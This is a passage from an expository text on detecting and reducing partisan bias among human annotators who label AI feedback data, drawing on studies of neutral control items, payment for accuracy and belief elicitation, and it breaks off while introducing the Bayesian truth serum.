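The experiment does not show which kind of motive affected the answers. Members of Team Spain may have come to believe the flattering statements, said "true" out of playful loyalty, or guessed that the researchers expected them to support their team. The experiment also lasted only a few minutes, so it cannot show how much of the gap between real Democrats and Republicans comes from motive. The effect could be larger for real partisans because they are far more attached to their party than anyone is to Team Spain. It could also be smaller, because they have had years to learn about politics, and people may be less swayed by what they want to be true when they know the subject. The result establishes that belonging to a side can change a true-or-false label, but the participants judged facts about two countries rather than AI outputs, so a developer could not use the size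 of the effect to correct labels.

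## Neutral control items as a baseline

A developer cannot assign annotators to political parties at random, but it can use neutral control items to check how the same annotators behave when neither side has anything to gain. A neutral counterpart to the two answers about the death penalty might be two answers about whether afternoon naps improve memory. One would give only the evidence in favour, and the other would give the evidence for and against.

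Suppose annotators score the one-sided death-penalty answer from 0 to 100, and opponents of the death penalty give it higher scores than supporters do. The opponents may be more lenient, or they may avoid the bottom of every scale. The supporters may be better at noticing missing evidence. Carelessness can also produce a gap, because random scores pull a group's mean towards about 50. These differences are unrelated to the death penalty, so they should also affect scores for the one-sided answer about naps.

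### Subtracting the neutral gap

Difference-in-differences is the gap between two groups on contested items minus their gap on neutral items:

DiD = (C_A − C_B) − (N_A − N_B)

C_A and C_B are the average labels that groups A and B give to contested items, and N_A and N_B are their averages on neutral items. In an invented example, opponents of the death penalty give the one-sided abolitionist answer 68 on average and supporters give it 48, a gap of 20. On the one-sided answer about naps, a neutral item, the averages are 62 and 55, a gap of 7. The difference-in-differences, (C_A − C_B) − (N_A − N_B), is 13, so about a third of the original gap was unrelated to the topic.

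The 13 points are not all motive. In the sum that describes a label, the quality term cancels within each gap. Habits cancel in the subtraction if they add the same amount to both kinds of label. This leaves

DiD = difference in knowledge + difference in values + difference in motive × stake

Neutral items cannot remove the effects of knowledge and values that matter for the death penalty but not for naps. These can also push judgments in the opposite direction from motive, so the true effect of motive may be larger or smaller than 13.

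### When habits change with the item

The method assumes that habits affect neutral and contested items equally. This assumption can fail, most obviously when the groups differ in skill. Suppose the neutral items are easy, and both groups spot 95 per cent of the errors in them. The contested items are harder, and the more skilled group spots 75 per cent of the errors while the other spots 60 per cent. The difference-in-differences is 15 percentage points, although nobody has a motive. If the neutral items are harder, the subtraction removes too much and can hide a real motive.

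An annotator's attention may also differ between neutral and contested items. Someone who skims a dull comparison about naps may read one about executions carefully, and in that case using the neutral items as a baseline would overestimate the annotator's carelessness on the contested ones.

Choices between two answers raise a further problem because equal shifts in reward don't produce equal shifts in percentages. Suppose group A likes long answers, which adds 1 to the reward of the longer answer in every pair. On a contested pair that splits group B evenly, this preference raises group A's share for the longer answer from 50 to 73 per cent. On a neutral pair where 88 per cent of group B already choose the longer answer, it raises group A's share only to 95 per cent. The gaps between the groups are 23 and 7 points, so the difference-in-differences is 16 points even though the preference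 is the same on both pairs. In log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the gap is 1 for both pairs, so the difference-in-differences is zero, as it should be. Developers should therefore compare log odds, or choose neutral pairs that divide annotators about as evenly as the contested ones.

Nobody can fully verify the assumption, since that would require labels for the same contested item with the stake removed. A partial check is to compute the difference-in-differences between two sets of neutral items, one easy and one hard, which should be close to zero. If it isn't, the groups' habits depend on difficulty, and the contested estimate is probably biased for the same reason.

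### The same numbers about skin cream and guns

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, matched difficulty very closely by using the same numbers for a neutral topic and a contested one. Each of their 1,111 American participants read one version of a fictional study and said what its results showed. The study either tested a cream for skin rashes or compared crime in cities that had banned concealed handguns with crime in cities that had not. Each topic had two versions, with the column headings swapped so that the same numbers supported opposite conclusions.

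The problem is hard because the largest numbers point to the wrong answer. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example:

| | Crime increased | Crime decreased | Share with an increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Someone who compares 223 with 107, or 223 with 75, will probably conclude that gun control increases crime. The shares in the last column support the opposite conclusion, but participants have to calculate them themselves.

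In the experiment by Kahan and colleagues, 59 per cent of participants chose the wrong answer. The researchers had also used a nine-question test to measure numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and a willingness to use it. Among participants who scored in the top tenth, 75 per cent were right about the skin cream but only 57 per cent about the gun ban. Their arithmetic was good enough for the task, so something about the topic must have interfered.

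Participants' politics made no meaningful difference to their answers about the cream, but on the gun ban they did better when the correct answer suited their side. Among people with low numeracy (three correct answers on the test), those whose side it suited were 25 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer than those on the other side. Among people with high numeracy (seven correct answers), the gap was 45 points. These figures are statistical model estimates, and the 20-point difference between the two gaps has a margin of error of 16 points. Because the gap on the neutral cream question was about zero, the difference-in-differences is roughly the same as the gap on the gun ban.

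Kahan and colleagues explain the larger gap among numerate people by arguing that people check an answer mainly when they dislike it. Those who dislike the answer that the big numbers suggest have a reason to look again, but only the numerate among them are likely to find the mistake. If this is right, hiring more skilled annotators could make partisan gaps worse.

Later studies mostly contradict that part of the result. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, found the partisan effect among 746 western Europeans who judged data on immigration policy, but no greater polarization among the highly numerate. Persson and colleagues (2021) also failed to reproduce the numeracy finding in a large study, *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically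 motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*, tested five contentious issues and found that more numerate participants read the tables more accurately whether or not the result suited their politics.

Ballarini and Sloman reported failing to replicate the effect while testing a way to reduce bias. But in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), guest writers on Kahan's site asked whether their study was a convincing replication.

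The partisan gap itself has held up better. Stagnaro and colleagues found that people were more accurate when a table agreed with their politics, even after adjusting for prior beliefs. That adjustment matters because the skin cream item cannot control for what people already think about guns. Participants were asked only what the data showed, so their opinions about gun control should have been irrelevant, but a participant who can't work out the arithmetic may fall back on what they expect to be true.

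The gap doesn't appear on every political topic. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* reports a similar experiment with 1,114 people on masks, vaccines, lockdowns and hydroxychloroquine, with skin cream as a comparison. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well throughout. In some scenarios, though, reversing the result changed accuracy a great deal for both parties. A developer who used just one contested and one neutral item could easily mistake a quirk of the wording for an effect of the topic.

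An item's difficulty also affects how much bias annotators show. Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023), in *Motivated Numeracy*, found that ideological bias in reading numerical information dropped significantly when they simplified the problem. An easy contested item may therefore show little bias in annotators who would be quite biased on a hard one. The participants were reading small tables for a survey. Checking a model's summary of a policy study requires similar skills, but the effect could be much larger or smaller.

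### Trust in news that should tell people nothing

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, controlled prior beliefs more directly. He asked Americans on Mechanical Turk factual questions with numerical answers, such as the murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Participants gave a guess that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then saw a message that the true answer was greater than their guess, or that it was less. The message came either from "True News", which was always right, or from "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants judged the probability that it came from True News, and more accurate judgments raised their chance of a bonus.

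If participants have reported their guess honestly, the message tells them nothing about its source. Let p be the probability of True News before the message arrives. The participant thinks the answer is equally likely to be above or below the guess, so each source is equally likely to send "greater than". By Bayes' rule,

P(True News given "greater than") = ½p / (½p + ½(1 − p)) = p

The calculation for "less than" is the same, so someone without a motive should trust both messages equally, whatever they believed about crime beforehand. Thaler's model of a motivated person adds φ × Δm to the log odds, where φ is how susceptible the person is to motivated reasoning and Δm is how much more attractive it is to believe the message is true than false. This product plays the same role as motive × stake in a label.

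The analysis covered 987 people who passed attention and comprehension checks, but the party comparisons left out the 90 who rated both parties equally. Across nine political topics, participants thought news favouring their party was 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than news against it (standard error 0.6). The gap was larger among stronger partisans and was statistically significant for eight of the nine topics when each was tested separately.

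Thaler also asked three neutral questions, about the latitude and longitude of the centre of the United States and about a random number. Participants trusted welcome political news 3.7 points more than messages on these neutral topics, and unwelcome political news 4.8 points less. The neutral questions were needed to show bias in both directions, because participants thought news was true 57 per cent of the time on average, and some of that trust may have been a general habit of trusting messages.

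The neutral questions also provided evidence against a rival explanation. On political topics, people trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News, because false messages pushed them further in the direction they were already wrong. This could happen without any motive if people shade their first guesses towards what they think others would say. But that habit should also have made them trust Fake News more on neutral topics, and it did not.

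Thaler considered several other objections. People might have misunderstood what Fake News was, or given a strategic first guess to make the second task easier, but their later answers and scores showed little sign of either. They might also have answered to support their party rather than to report what they believed. However, the half of participants who made a second guess were more likely to move towards a message that favoured their party, and someone who had already stated the party's preferred answer would have had no reason to move further. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, since people could have shown more support for their party in the second guess than in the first. People might also have answered the first question hastily and reached a more partisan estimate when they thought again, without wanting either answer to be true.

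Comparing welcome with unwelcome news gives stronger evidence than comparing either with neutral news. A question about longitude differs from one about murder rates in familiarity and interest as well as politics, so people may use the probability scale differently for the two. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later and confirmed the political results, but he left out the neutral questions. The split into 3.7 and 4.8 points therefore comes from a single sample.

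The design would be fairly easy to adapt for AI feedback. A developer could ask annotators for their best guess at a number, then show them two model answers, one above the guess and one below it by a similar amount. An annotator without a motive should have no strong reason to call either answer more accurate. Pairs on neutral topics would show whether the annotator simply prefers higher numbers.

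### Unstable labels are a different fault

Kahan and Thaler worked with survey participants, but Ghafouri and colleagues studied labels from AI feedback datasets and found that many annotators score similar items inconsistently. They used PRISM, in which people score answers from language models, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They paired similar items that the same person had rated and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

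In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 per cent) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7 per cent) in PluriHarms. The PRISM rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted. The paper's appendix reports a rate of about 55 per cent among 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold.

In the clearest example, one annotator gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the same exchange, in which a user wrote "Hello" and a model offered to help. Ghafouri and colleagues call such ratings non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no real opinion. They found 44 cases in which someone had given conflicting scores to the same exchange with the same model. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. Four looked like mistakes about the task, and one seemed to be a genuine but unsettled view. The classification relied partly on their own judgment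 of whether anyone could have a real preference about the content.

Wording also affected the ratings. One annotator gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, then gave a 0 to nearly the same request phrased in different technical terms. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7 per cent of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

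Ghafouri and colleagues measured each annotator's inconsistency by comparing how much their harm ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. The more consistent half rated content 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority classification for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Dropping inconsistent annotators to correct a safety dataset can therefore make it stricter as well as less noisy.

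The 18.6 per cent figure needs some caution. The test split annotators at the median and simulated panels of five, so it removed half the pool rather than a few very erratic people. Compared with panels from the full pool, panels of consistent annotators flipped 17 prompts, but panels of inconsistent annotators also flipped 11, so some flips may come from small panels and close votes. The measure could also count careful annotators as inconsistent. A theme can contain both mild and severe requests, and an annotator who distinguishes between them will give more varied scores than one who calls them all harmful.

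In a model of 97 PluriHarms annotators, race, gender, age, education, income, politics and several psychological measures all had small effects on inconsistency, and none was statistically significant. A developer could not find the inconsistent annotators by comparing identity groups.

Instability in an annotator's labels should be modelled as noise, separately from motive, which shifts labels in one direction and can make them more consistent. Suppose a conscientious annotator compares two nearly equal answers about the death penalty, with a reward difference of 0.5. The annotator picks the better answer 62 per cent of the time and, if repeat judgments are independent, gives the same label twice only 53 per cent of the time. An annotator whose motive raises the difference to 3 picks that answer 95 per cent of the time and gives matching labels 91 per cent of the time. A developer who filtered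 for consistency would therefore drop the conscientious annotator and keep the motivated one.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Their checks cannot detect people who interpret "helpful" differently but apply their own interpretation consistently. They also treat coherent positions across related items as a sign of genuine preference, so someone who always favours the same side would appear to have a genuine preference. Repeated items still help measure noise, but a developer needs items with different stakes to detect motive.

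### Building neutral items for preference data

A good neutral item has a real difference in quality and takes as much work to judge as the contested one. A greeting such as "Hello" is politically neutral, but it gives annotators almost nothing to judge. The person who rated it 10, 50 and 100 may still rate a substantial answer consistently.

The simplest approach is to match each neutral item to a contested one. The developer starts with a contested pair, such as the balanced and one-sided answers about the death penalty, and writes a pair about naps with the same flaw. The two pairs should be similar in length, reading level, tone, formatting and number of claims. If the one-sided answer about the death penalty cites two studies and leaves out the main objection, the one about naps should do the same. The instructions must also be the same for both pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues give the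 example of a mismatch in which one version asks whether a response is "accurate" and another asks whether it is "accurate and complete", which adds a second criterion.

A neutral control can look similar to the item it is matched with but be easier or harder to judge, so a separate group of annotators should label both first. The developer can then compare how long the two items take to label, how often repeat labels agree, and how evenly each item splits the annotators. Several controls on different topics are better than one, because any single topic may be unusual.

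The pretest must also establish that no side cares about the result. There should be plenty of suitable topics, since Kahan and colleagues point out that very few factual questions ever become symbols of group identity. But a developer may not know which topics have recently become political, so it can ask people from each group which answer they would prefer to be true and which would help their side. A small pretest is too imprecise to establish neutrality. If preferences on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, the difference between two groups of 50 people has a margin of error of about 10 points. With 800 people per group, the margin falls to about 2.5 points.

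Researchers should use the pretest to find neutral items in which the groups have equal stakes, even if their labels differ. If one group is more lenient, a fair neutral item should show that leniency. Selecting items that the groups already label the same way forces N_A − N_B towards zero, and the difference-in-differences becomes little more than the original gap.

Annotators should see neutral and contested items in random order, in the same session and at the same rate of pay. If all the neutral items come first, fatigue will affect only the contested ones, and a separate block may reveal the purpose of the test. If the developer repeats items to measure noise, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 20 other items between an item's two appearances and at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator. In their example, repeating 5 per cent of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

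Neutral items are easy to confuse with items that have a known right answer, which developers often use to check attention. Whether an item has a right answer and whether a side cares about it are separate matters:

| | Known right answer | No agreed right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A side has something to gain | What a table shows about a gun ban | Which answer about abolishing the death penalty is better |
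| No side has anything to gain | What a table shows about a skin cream | Which plan for a weekend in Lisbon is better |

A neutral item provides a baseline for comparing groups, so it doesn't need a correct answer and can be a matter of taste. Items with known answers let the developer score each annotator, even on a contested topic. Attention checks usually make poor baselines because they are deliberately easy. If nearly everyone passes, the results show almost nothing about differences in leniency or skill, and an annotator with a perfect score may still favour one side when the answers are close in quality.

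## Paying annotators for accuracy

When an item has a known right answer, a developer can pay annotators for getting it right. As a test, the developer can offer this accuracy incentive to a random half of the annotators and compare the partisan gap in the two halves. Because the split is random, both halves have the same knowledge and values on average. If the gap is smaller in the half offered the incentive, some annotators in the other half must have given less accurate answers than they could have. The best-known experiments paid survey participants to answer factual questions, so developers should be somewhat cautious about applying the results to AI feedback.

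### What a payment can move

Suppose a question asks whether unemployment fell under a president from the annotator's own party. The annotator thinks there is a probability q that the flattering answer is right. A correct answer earns a bonus b, and giving the flattering answer brings a satisfaction worth e in money, whether or not it is right. The flattering answer is then worth bq + e, and the unflattering one is worth b(1 − q). The annotator gives the unflattering answer only if

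b(1 − 2q) > e

If e is 30 cents and the annotator thinks the flattering answer has a 20 per cent chance (q) of being right, any bonus above 50 cents is enough. If the annotator puts q at 45 per cent, the bonus has to exceed $3. Once q reaches 50 per cent, no bonus is large enough, because the flattering answer is at least as likely to earn the bonus as the alternative.

A bonus also gives people a reason to think harder. Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about journalism, mentions a 2008 study of 1,200 Americans in which paying $1 for each correct answer raised accuracy on political knowledge questions by 11 per cent. Some careless answers favour a side. For example, a Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate might assume it is high because a Republican is president. Other careless answers are close to random, and these make a partisan gap look smaller than it is. If two groups sincerely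 differ by 30 points and a fifth of each group answers at random, the measured gap is 24 points, and a bonus that stopped the random answers would widen it. A bonus that leaves the gap unchanged may therefore have reduced both expressive and random answers, with the two effects cancelling out.

Any gap in judgments that remains when annotators are paid for accuracy may reflect sincere beliefs, but sincere beliefs can still be motivated. Thaler's participants, for example, trusted news more when it favoured their party, even though accurate judgments could earn them a bonus.

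### Experiments in which payment reduced the gap

*You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) analysed surveys from 2004 and 2008, when George W. Bush was president. The surveys asked representative samples of Americans about economic figures such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of people without health insurance. In 2004, a randomly chosen group earned $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, one group earned $2 per correct answer, and another read an appeal saying that accurate answers were really important to the research. Time limits made it hard to look up answers, and participants could not choose "don't know".

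Prior and colleagues measured bias by the direction of people's errors. Overstating how well the economy was doing usually made Bush's party look good, so it was a congenial error for a Republican and an uncongenial one for a Democrat. They defined partisan bias as the percentage of congenial errors minus the percentage of uncongenial ones. Without payment, 39.6 per cent of answers were congenial errors and 28.1 per cent were uncongenial errors, a bias of 11.5 points. With payment, the bias was 6.1 points. The difference of 5.4 points has a standard error of 2.6, so the true reduction could plausibly range from almost nothing to nearly the whole bias.

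The 2008 results allow a comparison between money and the unpaid appeal:

| | Congenial errors | Correct answers | Uncongenial errors | Partisan bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 9.9 points |
| Appeal for accuracy | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3.4 points |
| $2 per correct answer | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 3.8 points |

The appeal reduced bias about as much as the money did, which is encouraging for a developer with a small budget. But it hardly changed the share of correct answers. People made fewer errors that favored their own party and more that favored the other, so they may have been adjusting away from their first thought rather than working out the answer.

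The incentives made the most difference to people who knew a lot about politics. These people were more biased than others only when they had no incentive. This fits an expressive explanation, because people can report an unflattering fact only if they know it or can work it out. The effect of the incentives fell by about half when the question mentioned President Bush, although this drop was not statistically significant. If the drop is real, incentives work least well on items whose wording reminds annotators of their side, which is where developers most need them.

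In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) paid for "don't know" answers as well as correct ones. If only correct answers earn money, a person who doesn't know has to guess, and the guess will often favour their party. Suppose instead that a correct answer earns $1, "don't know" earns 60 cents, and an annotator gets 10 cents' worth of satisfaction from giving the flattering answer. If the annotator thinks the flattering answer has a 45 per cent chance of being right and the unflattering one 55 per cent, each is worth 55 cents to them, so "don't know" is the best choice.

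Small payments for correct answers, 17 cents each according to Nieman Lab, sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans on questions such as whether inflation rose under Ronald Reagan. Bullock and colleagues concluded that the apparent gulf in beliefs "may be more illusory than real". According to *A Measurement Gap?* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2023), Bullock, Prior and their colleagues attribute nearly half of the partisan gap to the way surveys measure it.

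Judging news headlines is closer to what annotators do when they check a model's claims. In four experiments with a total of 3,364 Americans, researchers showed people 16 political headlines, half of them true, and offered some participants up to $1 for correctly judging which were true. They measured partisan bias as the number of politically welcome headlines a person called true minus the number of unwelcome ones. Payment reduced this bias by about 30 per cent. In the first experiment, it fell from 1.91 headlines to 1.31.

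Nearly all of the change came from true headlines that suited the other party. In the first experiment, participants called 38 per cent of these true without payment and 52 per cent with it. Payment did not significantly change their judgments of false headlines or of true ones that suited their own party. Unpaid participants had apparently been rejecting unwelcome news that they could have recognised as true. Overall accuracy rose modestly, from 10.4 correct answers out of 16 to 11.0.

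The second of these experiments also paid some participants for picking out headlines that members of their own party would like. They made this judgment about each headline before judging whether it was true. The researchers scored people on the number of true headlines they called true minus the number of false ones they called true:

| Payment | Average score |
|---|---|
| For accuracy only | 3.01 |
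| For accuracy and for predicting what allies would like | 2.42 |
| None | 2.02 |
| For predicting what allies would like only | 1.78 |

Across the experiment, thinking about what their allies would like made people significantly worse at telling true from false. The difference between the bottom two rows could be chance, so there is better evidence that this thinking took away the benefit of accuracy payments than that it harmed people who weren't paid for accuracy. An annotator might face a similar mix of rewards if a developer pays for accuracy while a team leader or an online group of fellow workers approves of certain answers.

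### Experiments in which payment changed little

Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, reached a different conclusion about how sincere partisans are. Dolan (2020) describes the experiment in *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*. In it, 2,700 people marked statements as true or false, including a claim that millions of people had voted illegally in the 2016 presidential election. Before answering, participants chose one of five articles on the topic: one from a left-leaning source, one from a right-leaning source, one from a specialist source and two from mainstream outlets.

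Paying participants for correct answers only slightly reduced the divide between the parties, and paid participants chose partisan sources as often as unpaid participants did. Someone who only pretends to believe the party line should look for the most reliable source when money depends on it, so this result suggests that many paid participants trusted the partisan sources. Participants' choices also matched their usual reading, according to browsing records from 855 who agreed to share them. A follow-up in July 2020 offered 25 cents or $1 per question about COVID-19, and this did not change the level of partisan disagreement.

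The Polarization Research Lab says in its summary of the 2021 article that it remains unclear how participants reconciled their wrong answers with ample evidence against them. A developer cannot learn from payment alone whether a person never read the evidence or read it and found a reason to dismiss it.

Zhang and Rand (2023), in *Sincere or motivated?*, offered much more money. They had 3,206 Democrats and Republicans rate the truth of ten non-political headlines, such as one about a cardiologist's criticism of the keto diet, on a scale from 1 to 7. After rating each headline, participants saw another person's rating and then rated the headline again. The survey described that person as either a Democrat who had voted for Joe Biden or a Republican who had voted for Donald Trump. The rating they saw always equalled the average from three professional fact-checkers, rounded to a whole number,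 so everyone could earn the most by copying it.

Participants could earn up to $10 for their second rating in the high-stakes group and up to 1 cent in the other group. In the high-stakes group, a rating one step from the right answer earned $8, two steps earned $2, and anything further off earned nothing. Democrats moved less towards the advice when it came from a Republican, while Republicans followed advice from both parties about equally. The Democrats' bias was about the same at both levels of pay, which suggests that they didn't simply dislike agreeing with a Republican, since $10 should have given them a reason to put up with it.

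Zhang and Rand found a better explanation in Democrats' beliefs about the other side. When asked which party's supporters were better at the task, Democrats strongly favoured their own, and a $10 reward for an accurate estimate did not change this. They were mistaken, since the two parties' average errors were almost identical, at 2.0520 and 2.0522 points. But the mistake was easy to correct. Participants who learned that the other party had done better in 17 out of 20 comparisons shifted their estimates towards that party by about 19 percentage points.

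This result is weaker evidence than the large sample suggests. On Zhang and Rand's main measure, the $10 bonus did not significantly increase how much people followed advice in general, though it did on another measure. If a thousandfold increase in pay had little effect on how much people followed any advice, its failure to reduce partisan bias in whose advice they followed is less informative. Zhang and Rand also acknowledge that $10 might not be enough. For AI feedback, the finding matters most when annotators know or guess which model wrote an answer. Annotators who sincerely believe that a company's models are slanted may mark down those models' answers however much they are paid for accuracy.

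### Why the results differ

The studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. The estimate by Prior and colleagues is imprecise enough to allow a small effect, and Peterson and Iyengar did find some reduction. The studies also asked about different kinds of facts. Prior and colleagues asked about economic figures, which few people know well. Fewer than 3 per cent of their participants could estimate the poverty rate to within one percentage point. Many answers were therefore guesses made on the spot, and a bonus can change how people guess. Peterson and Iyengar deliberately asked about facts that were in dispute at the time, such as whether mass illegal voting had occurred. People have usually heard that claim before and may have made up their minds about it.

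Reading before answering may also have kept the gap wide in their experiment. If Democrats and Republicans read different articles, their honest beliefs could move further apart just before the researchers measured them. Rating a story about a diet, as in Zhang and Rand's task, gives people little chance to show support for a party, so there should be few expressive responses for payment to reduce.

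Shen and colleagues found that changing the question format could also shrink the partisan gap, without payment for correct answers. They asked Americans on Mechanical Turk nine questions on matters such as Barack Obama's birthplace and the causes of global warming. The version closest to commercial polls had no "don't know" option and mentioned that some people believed the wrong answer. Participants who saw this version were 35 percentage points more likely to choose the correct answer when it suited their party. With a "don't know" option and an introduction that discouraged guessing, the gap was 21 points. Removing only the mention of other people's beliefs did not shrink the gap.

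This 40 per cent reduction is close to what Prior and colleagues achieved with money. Developers who force annotators to choose between two model answers may be collecting partisan guesses in the same way. An option such as "no clear difference" would let unsure annotators avoid guessing. Annotators with a weak but real preference may also choose it, though, and the gap would then shrink because the labels contain less information.

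Shen and colleagues also varied the wording of economic questions in a national survey of 2,000 people. Some versions mentioned the Republicans' control of Congress and others the Democrats' control of the Senate. When the party named made the correct answer welcome to respondents, they were 14 points more likely to answer correctly about unemployment and 18 points more likely to do so about the budget deficit. Before paying for accuracy, a developer could therefore check whether its instructions or items name a side unnecessarily.

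### Answering for the examiner

Paying annotators for accuracy can shrink the partisan gap in their answers without revealing what they believe. They earn the bonus by matching an answer key, so a Republican who considers fact-checkers biased can earn it by reporting what a fact-checker would say. In that case, the payment has replaced the annotator's sincere answer with a guess about the answer key.

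The fourth headline experiment addressed this objection with an unpaid intervention. Participants read a short text about how most people value accuracy and think that sharing false content damages a person's reputation. They rated 44 per cent of true headlines from the other side as true, compared with 35 per cent among participants who received no intervention and 49 per cent among those who were paid. The text did not significantly reduce partisan bias overall. Since participants who read it earned nothing for matching the fact-checkers' answers, the increase is harder to explain as deference to fact-checkers. However, the researchers had also promised feedback on accuracy, so participants still had a reason to give the answers that would be marked correct. The appeal that Prior and colleagues tested has a similar weakness, because they told participants that they would see how many questions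 they had answered correctly.

The objection matters less when the right answer follows from material in front of the annotator. Annotators don't need to trust fact-checkers to see whether a model's summary misquotes a report, or to check the arithmetic in a table about a gun ban. For claims that rest on an outside authority, a developer could ask annotators both what they believe and which answer they think is in the key, and pay only for the second answer. If the parties differ in their beliefs but agree about the key, they know the official view and some of them reject it, a disagreement that a single paid question would have hidden.

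### Hidden items with known answers

No answer key can settle which of the two death-penalty answers is better, so a developer cannot pay directly for accuracy on that comparison. The developer can instead mix in items with known answers and base the bonus on those alone. If annotators cannot tell which items count toward the bonus, they have a reason to take care over all of them.

This weakens the incentive on each item. If a share h of the items count and each is worth a bonus b, an annotator who cannot identify them should treat any item as worth h × b. With 10 per cent of items counting and a $2 bonus, that is 20 cents. An annotator who values supporting their side at 30 cents would do so even when certain the answer was wrong. To make every item worth $2 to the annotator, the developer would have to offer $20 on each item that counts, which costs the same overall as paying $2 on all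 of them.

Annotators may also guess which items count. If every item with a known answer is about grammar or arithmetic, they can tell that a comparison of two essays on executions isn't one of them. Some of the hidden items therefore need to be about contested topics but still have an answer the developer can check. For example, the developer could plant a false quotation in one of two responses about gun control. It should plant such errors equally often in responses that favour each side, so that annotators don't learn to treat one side's responses as the safe choice.

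Even well-hidden test items do little to influence which of two accurate answers an annotator prefers, because that choice doesn't affect the bonus. The items are most useful for reducing carelessness and for comparing how annotators treat errors on each side.

### Predicting other people's labels

Belief elicitation offers a standard of correctness for items that have no right answer. The developer asks annotators to predict other people's answers and can later compare the predictions with the labels those people gave. Hube and colleagues asked annotators only to think about other people's answers.

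Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm (2024), in *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation*, tested this in two experiments with a total of 1,590 Democrats and Republicans. Participants annotated text of the kind that developers use to train AI systems, but they did not compare answers from a model. They read a definition of an argument and rated from 0 to 1 how strongly they agreed that each statement was an argument. The statements concerned disputed issues and included the claims that more guns mean less crime and that a higher minimum wage would help people out of poverty. The researchers chose statements on which a pilot study had found a partisan gap.

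In the first experiment, 1,260 people then predicted, as a range, the average label from a group that was half Democrats and half Republicans. A random half of the participants could earn a bonus for their prediction. A range of width W scored 1 − W if it contained the true average and nothing otherwise. A range from 0.5 to 0.7 could score 0.8, while a safer one from 0.4 to 0.8 could score only 0.6. In the second experiment, 330 people made separate predictions for Democrats and Republicans, without a bonus, and the researchers averaged the two.

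The gaps between Democrats and Republicans, measured by the difference in medians, were much smaller for predictions than for people's own judgments:

| | Own judgments | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, Democratic arguments | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| First experiment, Republican arguments | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Second experiment, Democratic arguments | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Second experiment, Republican arguments | 0.10 | 0.01 |

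The bonus made no notable difference to the predictions. The benefit came from changing the question, so a developer might get most of it without paying extra. Jakobsen and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that financial incentives can have side effects that harm annotation quality.

In the second experiment, participants' predictions for Democrats and for Republicans moved in opposite directions, so choosing the middle of the scale when unsure is unlikely to fully explain why people made similar predictions. But the predictions were not always accurate. For the Democratic arguments, predictions clustered below 0.6 while the true average was around 0.7, mainly because people overestimated how often Republicans would refuse to call these statements arguments.

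If the aim is to apply the rules correctly, a further problem is that the two groups came closer together by moving away from the answer that Jakobsen and colleagues considered right. The researchers had chosen only statements that they thought counted as arguments under the definition, so by their standard the best label was near the top of the scale. In the first experiment, participants' own judgments of the Democratic arguments averaged 0.72 among Democrats and 0.62 among Republicans, while their predictions averaged 0.59 and 0.56.

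Predictions vary much less from person to person than judgments do, so a handful of them can estimate the average of a large, balanced group fairly well. In simulations, predictions came closer than judgments to that average when there were fewer than 19 annotators per item. When all the annotators came from one party, predictions kept this advantage up to about 40 annotators. Developers often collect between one and five labels per item, so the advantage could matter in practice. But the simulations used only four statements, and Jakobsen and colleagues did not train a model on the predictions.

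If a developer wants to know what each annotator likes, predictions of what the pool prefers are a poor substitute for the annotator's own preference. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators prefer a balanced answer about the death penalty and 30 per cent prefer a one-sided one. If everyone predicts this split perfectly, they all give the same label, and the developer cannot tell who is in the 30 per cent. A model trained to serve different users differently could learn nothing from these labels about what the minority wants.

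Predictions of an average can also hide how divided people are. A perfect prediction would be 50 whether everyone scores an answer 50 out of 100 or half give it 0 and half give it 100. Where annotators act with some authority on behalf of the public, in Coyne's sense, replacing their own preferences with a forecast defeats the purpose of asking them. Annotators' stereotypes about other groups also affect their forecasts. A developer can avoid much of this loss by collecting both the judgment and the prediction, as Jakobsen and colleagues did.

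### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec proposed a scoring rule in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum, that keeps each person's own answer as the label and uses predictions only to decide the payment. Annotators give their own label and predict what share of the pool will choose each option. A label scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

information score for answer k = ln(x̄_k / ȳ_k)

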